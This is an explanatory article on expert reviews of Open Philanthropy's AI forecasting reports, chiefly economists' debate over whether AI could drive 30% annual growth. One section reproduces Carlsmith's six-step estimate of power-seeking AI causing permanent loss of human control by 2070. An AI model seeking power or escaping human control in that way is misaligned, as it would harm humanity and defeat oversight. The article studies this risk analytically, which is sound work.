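# Outside expert reviews of Open Philanthropy's AI worldview reports, 2020–2022

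## The reports and how the reviews were organised

Between 2020 and 2022 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, published several long reports on advanced artificial intelligence. Its researchers tried to estimate when such AI might arrive, whether it could make the world economy grow ten times faster, and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy asked economists, philosophers, AI researchers and others to criticise the reports, mostly in draft, and posted many of the reviews online with the authors' replies.

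Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took its present name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that the organisation changed its name because it now funds and advises alongside many donors.

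The forecasts were meant to help Open Philanthropy decide how much to spend on AI risk rather than on other causes. The larger AI's effect and the sooner it arrived, the stronger the case for this spending. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on AI risk, and in 2016 Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and leader, had argued that there was a better than 10% chance of "transformative" AI by 2036.

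People disagree about how much the reports' estimates affected Open Philanthropy's grants. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably destroy humanity, recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that two of the reports, Cotra's and Carlsmith's, represented the outlook that would govern his institute's chances of a grant. A commenter with some inside knowledge replied, also from memory, that the estimates made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders tend to act on scenarios where AI comes soon anyway, since those are easier to influence. The staff who compiled Open Philanthropy's 2024 list of writings on AI said that the organisation had no institutional view on the subject.

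### The five reports

David Roodman, an economist on the staff, wrote the first report, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (June 2020). He fitted a growth model to about 12,000 years of gross world product (GWP, the total value of final goods and services the world produces in a year) and used it to project future growth. His median date for explosive growth, meaning GWP growth above 30% a year compared with roughly 3% now, was 2043.

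Ajeya Cotra's draft of the same year was about AI itself. She took biological anchors, which are estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative system drawn from quantities such as the computation a human brain performs. She then projected when better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets would put that much training within reach. By transformative AI (TAI) she meant AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, and she gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and 80% by 2100. (The 50% date is 2055 in the summary table of Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, his public overview of 2021.)

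Her colleague Tom Davidson wrote two reports that approached the question from outside AI research. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, March 2021), he imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI began, and hears each year only how much labour and computing power has gone into AI and that nobody has yet succeeded. He asked what probability that person should give to human-level AI, able to do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Davidson set a starting probability from the record of comparable technological efforts, lowered it for the decades of failure, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. With other inputs he found plausible, the 2100 figure ranged from 5% to 35%.

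Davidson's June 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, addressed an objection to Cotra's forecast. If economists had good grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100, they would also have good grounds for ruling out the kind of AI she described this century. Davidson (2021) concluded that they did not have such grounds. In the accompanying blog post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he gave a probability of at least 10% to AI-driven explosive growth this century. This is roughly the product of a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. He also gave a probability of at least 25% to growth slowing until, by 2100, the world economy doubles only about every fifty years.

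Joe Carlsmith's draft, also of 2021, was on danger: would AI systems that seek power cause an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's future, by 2070? He broke the story into six steps and gave each a probability on condition that the earlier ones had happened. The review form that Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, filled in reproduces them:

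| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
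| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%.

### The growth theory behind the economic reports

Two of the five reports rely on a part of growth theory that most non-economists rarely encounter. Economists model an economy as a process that turns labour, capital (machines, buildings and other durable equipment) and technology into output. An input is accumulable if its stock rises when output rises. Machines are accumulable because people can spend part of this year's output on more of them, but land is not.

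Adding more of a single input usually raises output by less and less. In Davidson's example, giving a billion good laptops to the workers who need them most raises output, but once the world has ten billion, another billion adds very little because nobody is left to use them. If the number of workers doubles along with the machines, output should roughly double, because the result is a second copy of the same economy. If the stock of ideas doubles as well, output more than doubles, since any number of people can use one idea at once. Economists call this increasing returns.

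Growth speeds up over time when the inputs with increasing returns can also be accumulated. Suppose output equals K^b, where K is the stock of machines, and people reinvest a fixed share s of output in more machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock grows each year by the fraction s × K^(b−1). If b is below 1, that fraction shrinks as machines accumulate, and growth fades. If b is exactly 1, the fraction stays constant and growth is exponential. If b is above 1, the fraction rises with each added machine, and growth is super-exponential, meaning that its yearly percentage rate keeps increasing. With b at 1.2, for instance, doubling the machines multiplies output by about 2.3, which leaves 15% more to reinvest per machine, so the stock grows 15% faster. Davidson illustrates this with a 1962 model by the economist Frankel, in which machines raise output both directly, as equipment, and indirectly,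 because technology improves as a by-product of accumulating them.

On this theory, people were an accumulable input for most of history, because ideas such as better ways of farming produced more food, more food fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In Davidson's illustration, which uses invented numbers, a population doubles each time it finds a hundred new ideas. The first doubling might take 3,000 years, the second 1,000 and the third 300. This loop ended around 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children even as they grew wealthier, so new ideas made people richer but no longer more numerous. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns. Income per person in the leading economies settled at growth of about 2% a year, as a rising number of researchers offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

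AI matters here because software that can replace workers can be accumulated, as machines can. More ideas would lead to better and cheaper computers, which would allow more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and this loop could continue without needing a larger human population. If some essential tasks still needed humans, those tasks would become a bottleneck, limiting total output however fast the rest improved.

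Economists disagree about the historical half of this argument. Davidson himself notes that most papers on long-run growth instead describe a one-off structural change around the Industrial Revolution, and that such models give less reason to expect AI to speed up growth.

### What reviewers received, and what readers got

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, the economist Anton Korinek answered written questions from Open Philanthropy about an early draft of Davidson's June 2021 report. Some were open, such as whether the framing made sense, which important considerations were missing, and what the strongest objections were to models that predict explosive growth. Others were about whether Korinek believed a specific claim, such as that forecasters should trust those models only if labour is accumulable, and included Davidson's reasons for it. Davidson would probably put some version of the report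 online "if no game-changing considerations come up", and the last question was whether Korinek thought that was the right direction. Korinek thought it was, with some added generalisations and qualifications.

Carlsmith's reviewers got a more structured form, with twenty questions. For each step of the argument, they read a short summary, said whether they found it persuasive, and gave a rough probability of their own. A footnote explained how such a probability could be understood in terms of bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win a prize if a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than win the same prize if the event happens. Reviewers sent the form to one of Carlsmith's colleagues, who would pass the answers on to him by default, and they could add private remarks in a separate email.

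Reviewers worked with Carlsmith's numbers in front of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a matching estimate from someone who had not seen those numbers. Aschenbrenner disagreed sharply with some of them, but on two steps he wrote that he would "accept" Carlsmith's figure, and on a third that it seemed right.

The last two questions on the form were whether Open Philanthropy could publish the reviewer's answers and whether it could name the reviewer. Open Philanthropy preferred to include names, as context for readers, but accepted anonymity, which two of the twelve people whose reviews of Carlsmith's report are public chose. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist who works on AI, declined publication in that format. Davidson likewise linked only to reviews whose writers had given permission. The published reviews may therefore be milder or harsher than the full set, and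 outsiders cannot tell which.

Authors wrote their replies into the review documents. Carlsmith answered Aschenbrenner point by point, often at greater length than the objection. In Korinek's document, Davidson marked where he had since changed the text. On the theory above, Korinek had advised him to stop focusing on labour and ask about returns to *all* accumulable inputs, and Davidson rewrote the report in those terms. *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* contains Ben Jones's review and a running discussion between Jones and Davidson. A commenter in the discussion that Yudkowsky started recalls these investigations taking more than a year, with expert review as a slow "last mile" before publication.

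As for money, Karnofsky wrote that "we commissioned external expert reviews", which leaves open whether reviewers received a fee.

The procedure only partly resembles academic peer review. At a journal, an editor who did not write the paper chooses the referees and can refuse to publish it. Here the author's employer organised the reviews and published the result, and no reviewer had a veto. The closest thing to one was the question to Korinek about publishing, which was a request for advice. But journals usually keep referee reports confidential, while here anyone can read what Jones or Aschenbrenner disliked and judge whether the reply answers it.

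### Who read which draft

The economists Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl read the final version of the explosive growth report, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner. Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel read earlier drafts, and Davidson warns that he had updated the report significantly since some of the reviews. Objections in the reviews of earlier drafts may therefore concern passages that no longer exist. The reviews of the final version address the text as published, but they came too late to change it much.

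For the March report, Davidson thanks the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern for reviewing the full text, and lists the readers of earlier drafts separately.

Not all the reviewers were outsiders. Roodman, a colleague, reviewed drafts of the explosive growth report in depth. He was well informed but hardly detached, since one of Davidson's aims in the report was to assess Roodman's model. The panels also overlapped, so there were fewer independent reviewers than reviews. Garfinkel read drafts of both Davidson reports and reviewed Carlsmith's, and Aschenbrenner reviewed two of the three.

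When Carlsmith posted the reviews of his report on a web forum, one reader called the list of reviewers surprising, though everyone on it was "individually great", and pointed in particular to the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers. The reply from Open Philanthropy's side was that it had approached some reviewers because they were likely to disagree with Carlsmith, in either direction, and it wanted their best objections. It had picked others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Some came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford for philosophers and economists, and a few came in other ways. Open Philanthropy would welcome more reviews from machine-learning researchers, according to the reply, but learning how they in particular reacted "wasn't our priority here".

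This is a fair way to collect objections but a poor way to sample expert opinion, so the spread of probabilities on Carlsmith's forms is not a reliable guide to the view of a field. The gap matters especially for the third of his six steps, on how hard safe systems are to build, because that is largely a question about machine learning.

### Karnofsky's public case

Karnofsky used the reviews in a 2021 series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He estimated the chance of transformative AI, which he defined more loosely than Cotra, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He then addressed readers' natural objection that if this were right, experts would be saying so.

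Karnofsky's answer relied on the reviews. Machine-learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's report, economists had reviewed the one on explosive growth, and academics who study probability and uncertainty had reviewed the one on semi-informative priors. He wrote that some reviewers had disagreed significantly, but none of the disagreements seemed to him to show a report contradicting a clear consensus among experts or in the literature. He described the process as an attempt to prove himself wrong. He and his colleagues had first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but could not state the argument precisely enough for anyone to refute it, so they wrote it out in reports and then sought reviews. He thought the hypothesis had held up, and he believed it more strongly than before.

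He acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported his claims, and he doubted that anyone's credentials made them an expert on when transformative AI would come. This weakens the test he had just described, since a report can hardly contradict the consensus of a field that does not exist. The reviewers had also answered narrower questions than his. Korinek, for example, gave his opinion of growth models and did not have to say whether this was the most important century.

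According to a footnote in the essay, two of the reports Karnofsky relied on, a study of past AI forecasts and Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, had no reviews. Reviewers did see much of Roodman's analysis indirectly, through Davidson's discussion of it. A year later, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Grilo and Holm looked for weaknesses in the essay and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports behind it.

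## Economists on whether AI could raise growth to 30% a year

Few economists expected anything like explosive growth when Davidson wrote his June 2021 report. In the most comprehensive survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. He gave this limited weight because respondents had seen growth data only for 1900–2000 and were not asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. His reviewers, by contrast, had read the case for explosive growth before they answered.

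The report's appendix links to eight reviews:

| Reviewer | Post in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Ben Jones | Professor at the Kellogg School of Management, Northwestern University |
| Dietrich Vollrath | Professor of economics, University of Houston |
| Paul Gaggl | Economist, University of North Carolina at Charlotte |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Recent graduate of Columbia University |
| Anton Korinek | Economist, University of Virginia |
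| Jakub Growiec | Professor, SGH Warsaw School of Economics |
| Philip Trammell | Economist, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |

A later web version from Open Philanthropy adds a ninth reviewer, Ege Erdil, who read the final text.

### Jones and Davidson on historical precedent

Ben Jones had already written a well-known paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, and Davidson's report discusses it at length. Ben Jones called the report balanced and clear. He declined to give a probability, but said growth of 30% a year struck him as "very unlikely".

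Davidson argued, in part, that growth had already risen tenfold, from about 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise would have some precedent. Jones replied that the ratio depends heavily on the starting figure. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, which by the same reasoning would be a precedent for 300% a year. If it was often zero, the ratio is infinite. Early growth must have been very low, because projecting modern growth rates backwards from 1870 soon implies that people were too poor to feed themselves. Jones thought the record showed only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

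Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said he was now less inclined to rely on it. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600. The first, who turned out to be right, points out that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and might do so again. The second answers that growth has only ever risen by 0.3 points, and that at 3% the economy would double every 25 years, which is crazy. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that societies had sustained through several doublings of GWP, which would stop anyone from choosing a starting figure near zero.

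The example works partly because Davidson set it before a great acceleration. Someone who used the same reasoning in 1920 would still be waiting a century later for the next tenfold rise. The argument does answer people who dismiss 30% out of hand, which is all Davidson claimed for it.

Jones also illustrated how fast 30% growth is. Living standards would double about every two and a half years and be roughly 1,000 times higher after 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700). Average income in the United States is about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so living standards would have to make ten times the gains of all human history in those 25 years. Davidson answered that much of the technical progress before 1500 had gone into feeding more people, so income per person understates that progress. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would contain about as much progress as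 the past hundred years. Jones conceded that he might have overstated the comparison.

He added that the plausibility of 30% growth depends heavily on how long it lasts. A century of it would multiply income by 250 billion, which he considered practically the same as a mathematical singularity, where output becomes infinite. If Davidson meant a limited period, such as a decade, "then things seem more plausible". Davidson agreed that such growth is less plausible over longer periods. This narrowed the disagreement considerably, since the report defines explosive growth by its rate and does not say how long it must continue.

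### Replacing equipment and overcoming resistance

Growth at that speed would make most existing equipment obsolete every few years. Jones gave the example of travel, where the move from horses to aeroplanes replaced most stables with airports, supply chains and trained pilots. A technology 1,000 times more productive than aeroplanes would presumably need an even larger change, in a fraction of the time.

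Owners of old equipment, and workers whose skills depend on it, would try to block the change. Even at ordinary growth rates, governments struggle with demands for protection. Jones pointed out that most people live in countries that have not managed to use existing technology, often because of how they are governed.

Davidson looked for routes to higher output that would avoid these costs. Some people consume more than $1 million a year, while average GWP per person was about $10,000. If AI allowed everyone to live like them, GWP per person would rise a hundredfold, which over 18 years would mean growth of 30% a year. He thought this would not need much new infrastructure. That is hard to believe, since living that way includes a great deal of travel and large houses, which would have to be built for billions of people.

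Jones had taken the report to be about growth at the technological frontier, in countries such as the United States, like most research on AI and growth. Catch-up growth in poor countries is a separate subject, in which economists emphasise weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. He granted that faster growth would be "more within reach" if AI somehow did. Davidson accepted that the research does not address governance, but argued that a shortage of skills also keeps countries poor and that AI could supply skills directly. He noted that skilled migrants to poor countries usually earn high salaries there, though somewhat less than in rich ones.

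Davidson's other route to faster growth was through services. An AI system that learns as well as the best humans could become an expert in medicine, law, teaching or coding, and people could run as many copies as they liked. It could also guide plumbers and factory workers in real time. Where the law required a human professional, that person might only need to approve the AI's work.

Jones expected doctors, lawyers and unionised government workers to resist automation. If a human still had to do part of a job, that part would limit the gain. Davidson agreed that politics could delay explosive growth significantly, but did not think it could prevent it permanently. He argued that a single region that allowed full automation would grow explosively, and that others would either copy it or end up with a small share of gross world product. This reasonably answers the objection about local resistance,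 but it assumes that one region could obtain the chips, energy and raw materials it needed while the rest of the world held back.

### Bottlenecks

Jones put most weight on bottlenecks. As some goods become cheap, spending moves towards whatever remains expensive, such as electricity, mending a broken leg or getting across town, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested a record 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Such machines have done little for GDP lately, because they made corn cheap. Agriculture's share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of percent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

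AI could avoid the problem in production if it automated everything, because people could then keep adding machines. Jones doubted that even full automation would be enough. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but passengers want to arrive sooner, and more cars on the road may mean more congestion. To make travel vastly more productive, someone has to invent a much faster vehicle.

That leaves innovation, where Jones also expected delays. Any set of facts fits infinitely many theories, so researchers need new experiments to choose between them. Even a very clever AI system that needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its ideas would have to wait for people to build one. Jones also wrote that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work. This point is weaker now, because AI has advanced a long way since 2021, especially in mathematics and programming.

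Davidson granted that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI could provide only services, but he thought expert work was so scarce that output could rise a great deal first. Jones saw no reason for the slowdown to be delayed, because prices fall as quantities rise. Davidson also replied that a growing population of AI systems could work on whatever people still valued, for example by researching radical life extension or designing robots for construction.

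In the report, Davidson gave an 80% chance that AI and robots able to replace human workers would tend to drive explosive growth if they arrived this century, and a 25% chance that some unanticipated bottleneck would prevent it. Together these give about a 60% chance of explosive growth, which he thought might be too low. He wrote that he had done "very little research" on the possibility of a bottleneck, the objection Jones considered most important. The later version from Open Philanthropy has the same sentence and the same 25%.

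### What automating half of all tasks would be worth

Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how large the gain would be if AI took over half of the tasks in the economy and became infinitely productive at them. Jones said that income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple.

Neither of them showed the working, and the reconstruction that follows is the present author's own. Let A be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and B the output of the rest. With equal weights, a standard formula for total output is

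Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one kind of output can replace the other. When it is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer output limits Y. If A and B both start at 1, Y is also 1. As A grows without limit and B stays at 1, A^ρ shrinks to zero and Y rises toward 2^(−1/ρ).

Davidson used a ρ of −½, which he understood to be a standard value. That gives an elasticity of 2/3, and output rises to four times its old level. With an elasticity of 1/2, output doubles. Jones's 50% increase would require an elasticity of about 0.37. Jones may instead have weighted the tasks differently. With an elasticity of 1/2, output would rise by exactly 50% if the automated tasks accounted for a third of spending.

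The gap widens as AI takes over more tasks. If it takes over a share f of them, output is multiplied by (1−f)^(1/ρ):

| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (Davidson) | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.37 (fits Jones's figure) | 1.5 | 3.9 | 15 |

These figures hold output in the remaining tasks fixed. If displaced workers moved into those tasks and doubled their output, every number would double.

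The speed of automation matters as much as the elasticity. A fourfold rise in output can sustain 30% growth for only about five years, and spread over twenty years it adds about 7% a year. So automating half of all tasks would at best produce a brief burst of explosive growth, even with Davidson's number. For explosive growth to last longer, AI has to take over nearly all tasks or keep improving the ones that remain.

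### Vollrath on leisure and demand

Asked about a world where AI can replace humans in all tasks, Vollrath still put the chance of explosive growth at only perhaps 20% for productivity and "Like 0% low" for GWP.

People work less as they get richer. If productivity rose 30% a year and only a third of that reached wages, pay would double every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35, and could retire or work fifteen hours a week. If people cut back on work and investment as fast as productivity rose, gross world product would not grow at all.

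Vollrath's other argument was about demand. People want a variety of products rather than, say, a dozen refrigerators, so when one product becomes cheap they spend less on it in total and more on other things. Growth in overall productivity is an average across products, weighted by spending, and spending keeps shifting to the products that improve slowly. If productivity doubles every year in one product and never improves in another, average growth falls towards zero. This is close to Jones's argument about bottlenecks, but Vollrath added that people may want some things to stay inefficient. For example, he did not want dinner with his wife at a nice restaurant to go faster. He thought two things could prevent this slowdown: AI that improves every product quickly, or a stream of new products for people to spend on.

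Davidson replied that AI might replace workers, so people could take more leisure without output falling. He also noted that average world income was about a sixth of the American average, which left plenty of unmet demand. Vollrath called the second point a good counter-argument, though at 30% growth everyone would soon be rich enough for his objection to apply.

Vollrath found Davidson's appeal to the very rich less persuasive. Jeff Bezos does not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators as Vollrath, and probably buys things like hand-spun suits, which are deliberately made with a lot of labour. Vollrath illustrated this with 99 ordinary people who each consume one unit of goods, made with one unit of inputs, and one Bezos who consumes 10,000 units that need two inputs each. If everyone consumed like Bezos, productivity would fall slightly, from just over half a unit of goods per unit of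 inputs to exactly half. But total consumption would rise about a hundredfold. GWP measures output, so the example shows that explosive growth would need a hundredfold increase in inputs, which self-replicating robots might supply.

When Davidson asked about such robots, Vollrath conceded that people might always want better health, and so could have reason to keep building robots for medical research. He was sure that productivity would eventually level off, but was open to this happening at 100 or 1,000 times today's level, decades or centuries from now. That is hard to reconcile with a near-zero probability of 30% growth this century, and he gave no revised figure. Davidson accepted that demand made 30% growth less likely, but did not think it ruled out such growth.

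Vollrath also thought the report treated acceleration as the default and left sceptics to argue against it. He would have started from modern growth of around 2% per person and asked what could change it. Davidson said he had meant to compare two possible defaults but that the abstract gave a different impression, and he edited it.

### Gaggl on the limits of consumption

Gaggl, who spent about seven hours on his review, was the most favourable of these reviewers. He thought AI might replace people in finding new ideas even if humans still had to make the resulting products, and saw no reason to rule out 30% growth for some time.

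Gaggl asked how long 30% growth could last before people had all they could consume. He took $4 billion, roughly the increase in Bill Gates's wealth between 2017 and 2018, as a rough upper limit on what one person could consume in a year. Gross world product per person was about $23,000. At 30% growth, it would reach $4 billion in about 46 years, or about 56 if the population grew to 100 billion. At 2% growth, it would take 600 to 800 years.

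As Vollrath's remarks about Bezos show, a gain in wealth is not consumption, so the real limit may be much lower. If it were $1 million a year, the world would reach it in about 14 years. Under Gaggl's argument, explosive growth could therefore last a few decades at most, unless people find new things to want. Davidson suggested better technology could keep raising the value of what people consume without using more resources. Gaggl agreed this was possible, but thought people might then want variety or happiness that GWP would not measure.

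### Korinek on what GWP leaves out

Korinek asked whether GWP would reflect economic growth from AI at all. GWP counts final goods, meaning what humans consume and the equipment they invest in. A new server farm counts as investment, but the energy and maintenance that an AI system uses mostly count as intermediate goods, which GWP leaves out.

Korinek imagined two islands that trade with each other, one inhabited by humans and the other by AI systems. The humans sell oil and other simple goods, and their technology barely changes. The AI island's technology doubles every year, and it sells the humans advanced services. But those services are a small part of what the humans buy, and energy costs them more each year. GDP grows modestly when measured on the human island, but almost doubles every year when measured on the AI island. Korinek called an AI take-off with a stagnant human economy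 one of his central scenarios, and thought human living standards might even fall.

This complicates Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which depends on GWP growth, because an AI economy could outgrow the human one without meeting the definition. GWP would probably capture part of the change, since the AI systems would need new server farms. In the published reviews, Davidson discussed this only in his exchange with Jones, where he said he wanted to distinguish human GDP from "AI GDP" more clearly in future. He thought AI GDP could plausibly grow at 30% for longer.

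### Work on bottlenecks since 2021

Later theoretical work has mostly clarified the conditions for explosive growth. In their survey of the field, revised in September 2025, Trammell and Korinek explain how it could follow if machines became a close enough substitute for labour, but they do not estimate how likely that is. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* is more specific about bottlenecks. Erdil wrote it with Tamay Besiroglu, with support from Open Philanthropy. In their model, AI that automates many but not all tasks can still cause a short surge of explosive growth if the automation happens quickly, for instance in under ten years. This result agrees with the arithmetic above and with Jones's remark that a limited period was more plausible.

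## Roodman's growth model and the evidence from economic history

When Davidson told Jones that growth had already risen tenfold, he was relying on GWP estimates that his colleague David Roodman had assembled a year earlier. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, meant his projection as a check on the usual forecast. A forecaster who looks at the details would expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up. Roodman tried to provide an "outside view" of economic growth, which sets the details aside and looks at the record of similar cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that forecasts improve when people also take such a view.

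### The equation and the forecast

Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with about 4 million people, each living on $400 a year in 1990 dollars, a standard figure for bare subsistence. That gives a gross world product (GWP) of $1.6 billion, which grew to $73.6 trillion by 2019. The early data are sparse, with 5,000 years between the first two points. Most people lived close to subsistence until 1800, so the older GWP figures are mainly population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income.

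The core of the model is one equation:

growth rate = s × GWP^B

The economy grows at a constant rate s if B is zero, but growth speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is above zero. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. An economy growing at 3% a year would grow at 4.4% after one doubling, 6.4% after two and roughly 30% after six.

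Each doubling of output takes only 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take about three times as long as the first. The equation therefore implies infinite output at a definite date.

Roodman showed that his equation is a special case of standard growth models if people reinvest output in every input, including technology and population. In his example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling the workers, skills and machines doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it triples every input, and output rises ninefold to 36.

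Because history does not follow a smooth curve, Roodman added a random term to his model, using mathematics that economists had developed for pricing financial options. A random shock to gross world product (GWP) also changes its growth rate, so the shock affects all later output. When he ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, one reached infinite output by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE. Actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of simulations.

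Starting from actual GWP in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Davidson reports the model's median for the first year of growth above 30% as 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The fitted model gives a chance of only about 1 in 10^69 of avoiding it, assuming the equation itself is correct, which is the main point in dispute.

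### How Roodman read the prediction of infinity

An earlier forecast of this kind soon proved wrong. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population data and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

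Roodman did not expect infinite output either. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he explains that a model can describe the past well and still fail once the economy moves far outside the range of the data. For example, his equation assumes that new ideas spread instantly. Real delays would be enough to prevent infinite output, but not very large growth. He took the result as a sign that some kind of economic explosion would follow if the long-run pattern continued, most plausibly through AI.

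When Roodman added natural resources that are depleted by economic activity to his model, the simulated economy took off and then crashed as the resources ran out. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

### Garfinkel and the ancient data

Open Philanthropy did not post a separate set of reviews of Roodman's paper. Garfinkel and the economist Chad Jones had commented on earlier versions, and Roodman invited more comments when he put the draft online. Public criticism came mainly from Garfinkel's September 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, and the reviews of Davidson's report on explosive growth.

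Everyone in this debate accepts that the economy grows much faster now than it did a thousand years ago, but Garfinkel asked when the growth rate had risen. Roodman's model builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 work on the feedback loop between population and ideas. If this loop drove history, the growth rate should have been rising gradually for thousands of years before the first factories. Most rival theories treat the industrial revolution as a separate change, so the growth rate could have been flat before it. Only pre-industrial data can distinguish between the two, and those are the least reliable data in the series. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose historical population figures are widely used, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

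Garfinkel thought the data from ancient times were too poor to show a steady acceleration. He suggested that growth might instead have risen once, gradually, between about 1500 and 1900. He also doubted that new ideas were the main source of growth before the industrial revolution, and thought it would be surprising if so few parameters could describe ten thousand years of varied history.

Roodman agreed with much of this in the discussion that followed, but he thought Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel had focused on whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, as Kremer had found for population. But any B above zero leads to infinite output, and Roodman estimated it at 0.55. He also objected that Garfinkel had not specified a statistical model, so nobody could say how far the data would have to stray from a theory to count against it.

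The point about B is correct, but it does not make the ancient data better. If growth was flat until 1500 and then rose once, a curve fitted to the whole period would still give a B above zero.

Roodman's own results supported Garfinkel on the industrial revolution. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even when he included all the earlier data. Roodman concluded that growth in the 19th century had broken with the past. He was open to the idea that growth rises in episodes, and thought it quite possible that the episodes were over. But he did not think an episodic history made another acceleration unlikely. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson had described history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last, and suggested that in the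 next one the economy would double in a matter of days.

Davidson examined how much the poor data mattered. Roodman had moved all the figures to the top and then to the bottom of their uncertainty ranges, and the median forecast date changed by less than five years, because growth was clearly much lower in the past whatever the exact figures. But Davidson accepted that true growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE. That would undermine the evidence for Kremer's loop but hardly change the forecast, so the forecast's stability does little to defend the model.

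Some evidence for the loop does not depend on the GWP series. Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120, but Davidson noted that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. He concluded that the loop probably played an important part in long-run growth, alongside major structural changes around the industrial revolution. Karnofsky reached a similar view in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

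### Korinek on extrapolation

Korinek was wary of projecting any long-run growth pattern, whether steady or accelerating. He compared economic growth to the growth in the size of organisms, which had only one cell for billions of years before larger ones appeared fairly suddenly, eventually including dinosaurs. Someone who extended that trend would have predicted animals tall enough to reach the moon.

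He thought several unrelated processes might have produced the accelerating growth of recent millennia, and that the steady growth of the past two centuries might also be a coincidence. He put some weight on each pattern continuing and "significant weight" on neither continuing. He preferred to explain the industrial revolution as a structural break, a change in how the economy works that makes earlier trends a poor guide to later ones. Davidson agreed that every growth model might be missing something important, and revised the report to make this clear.

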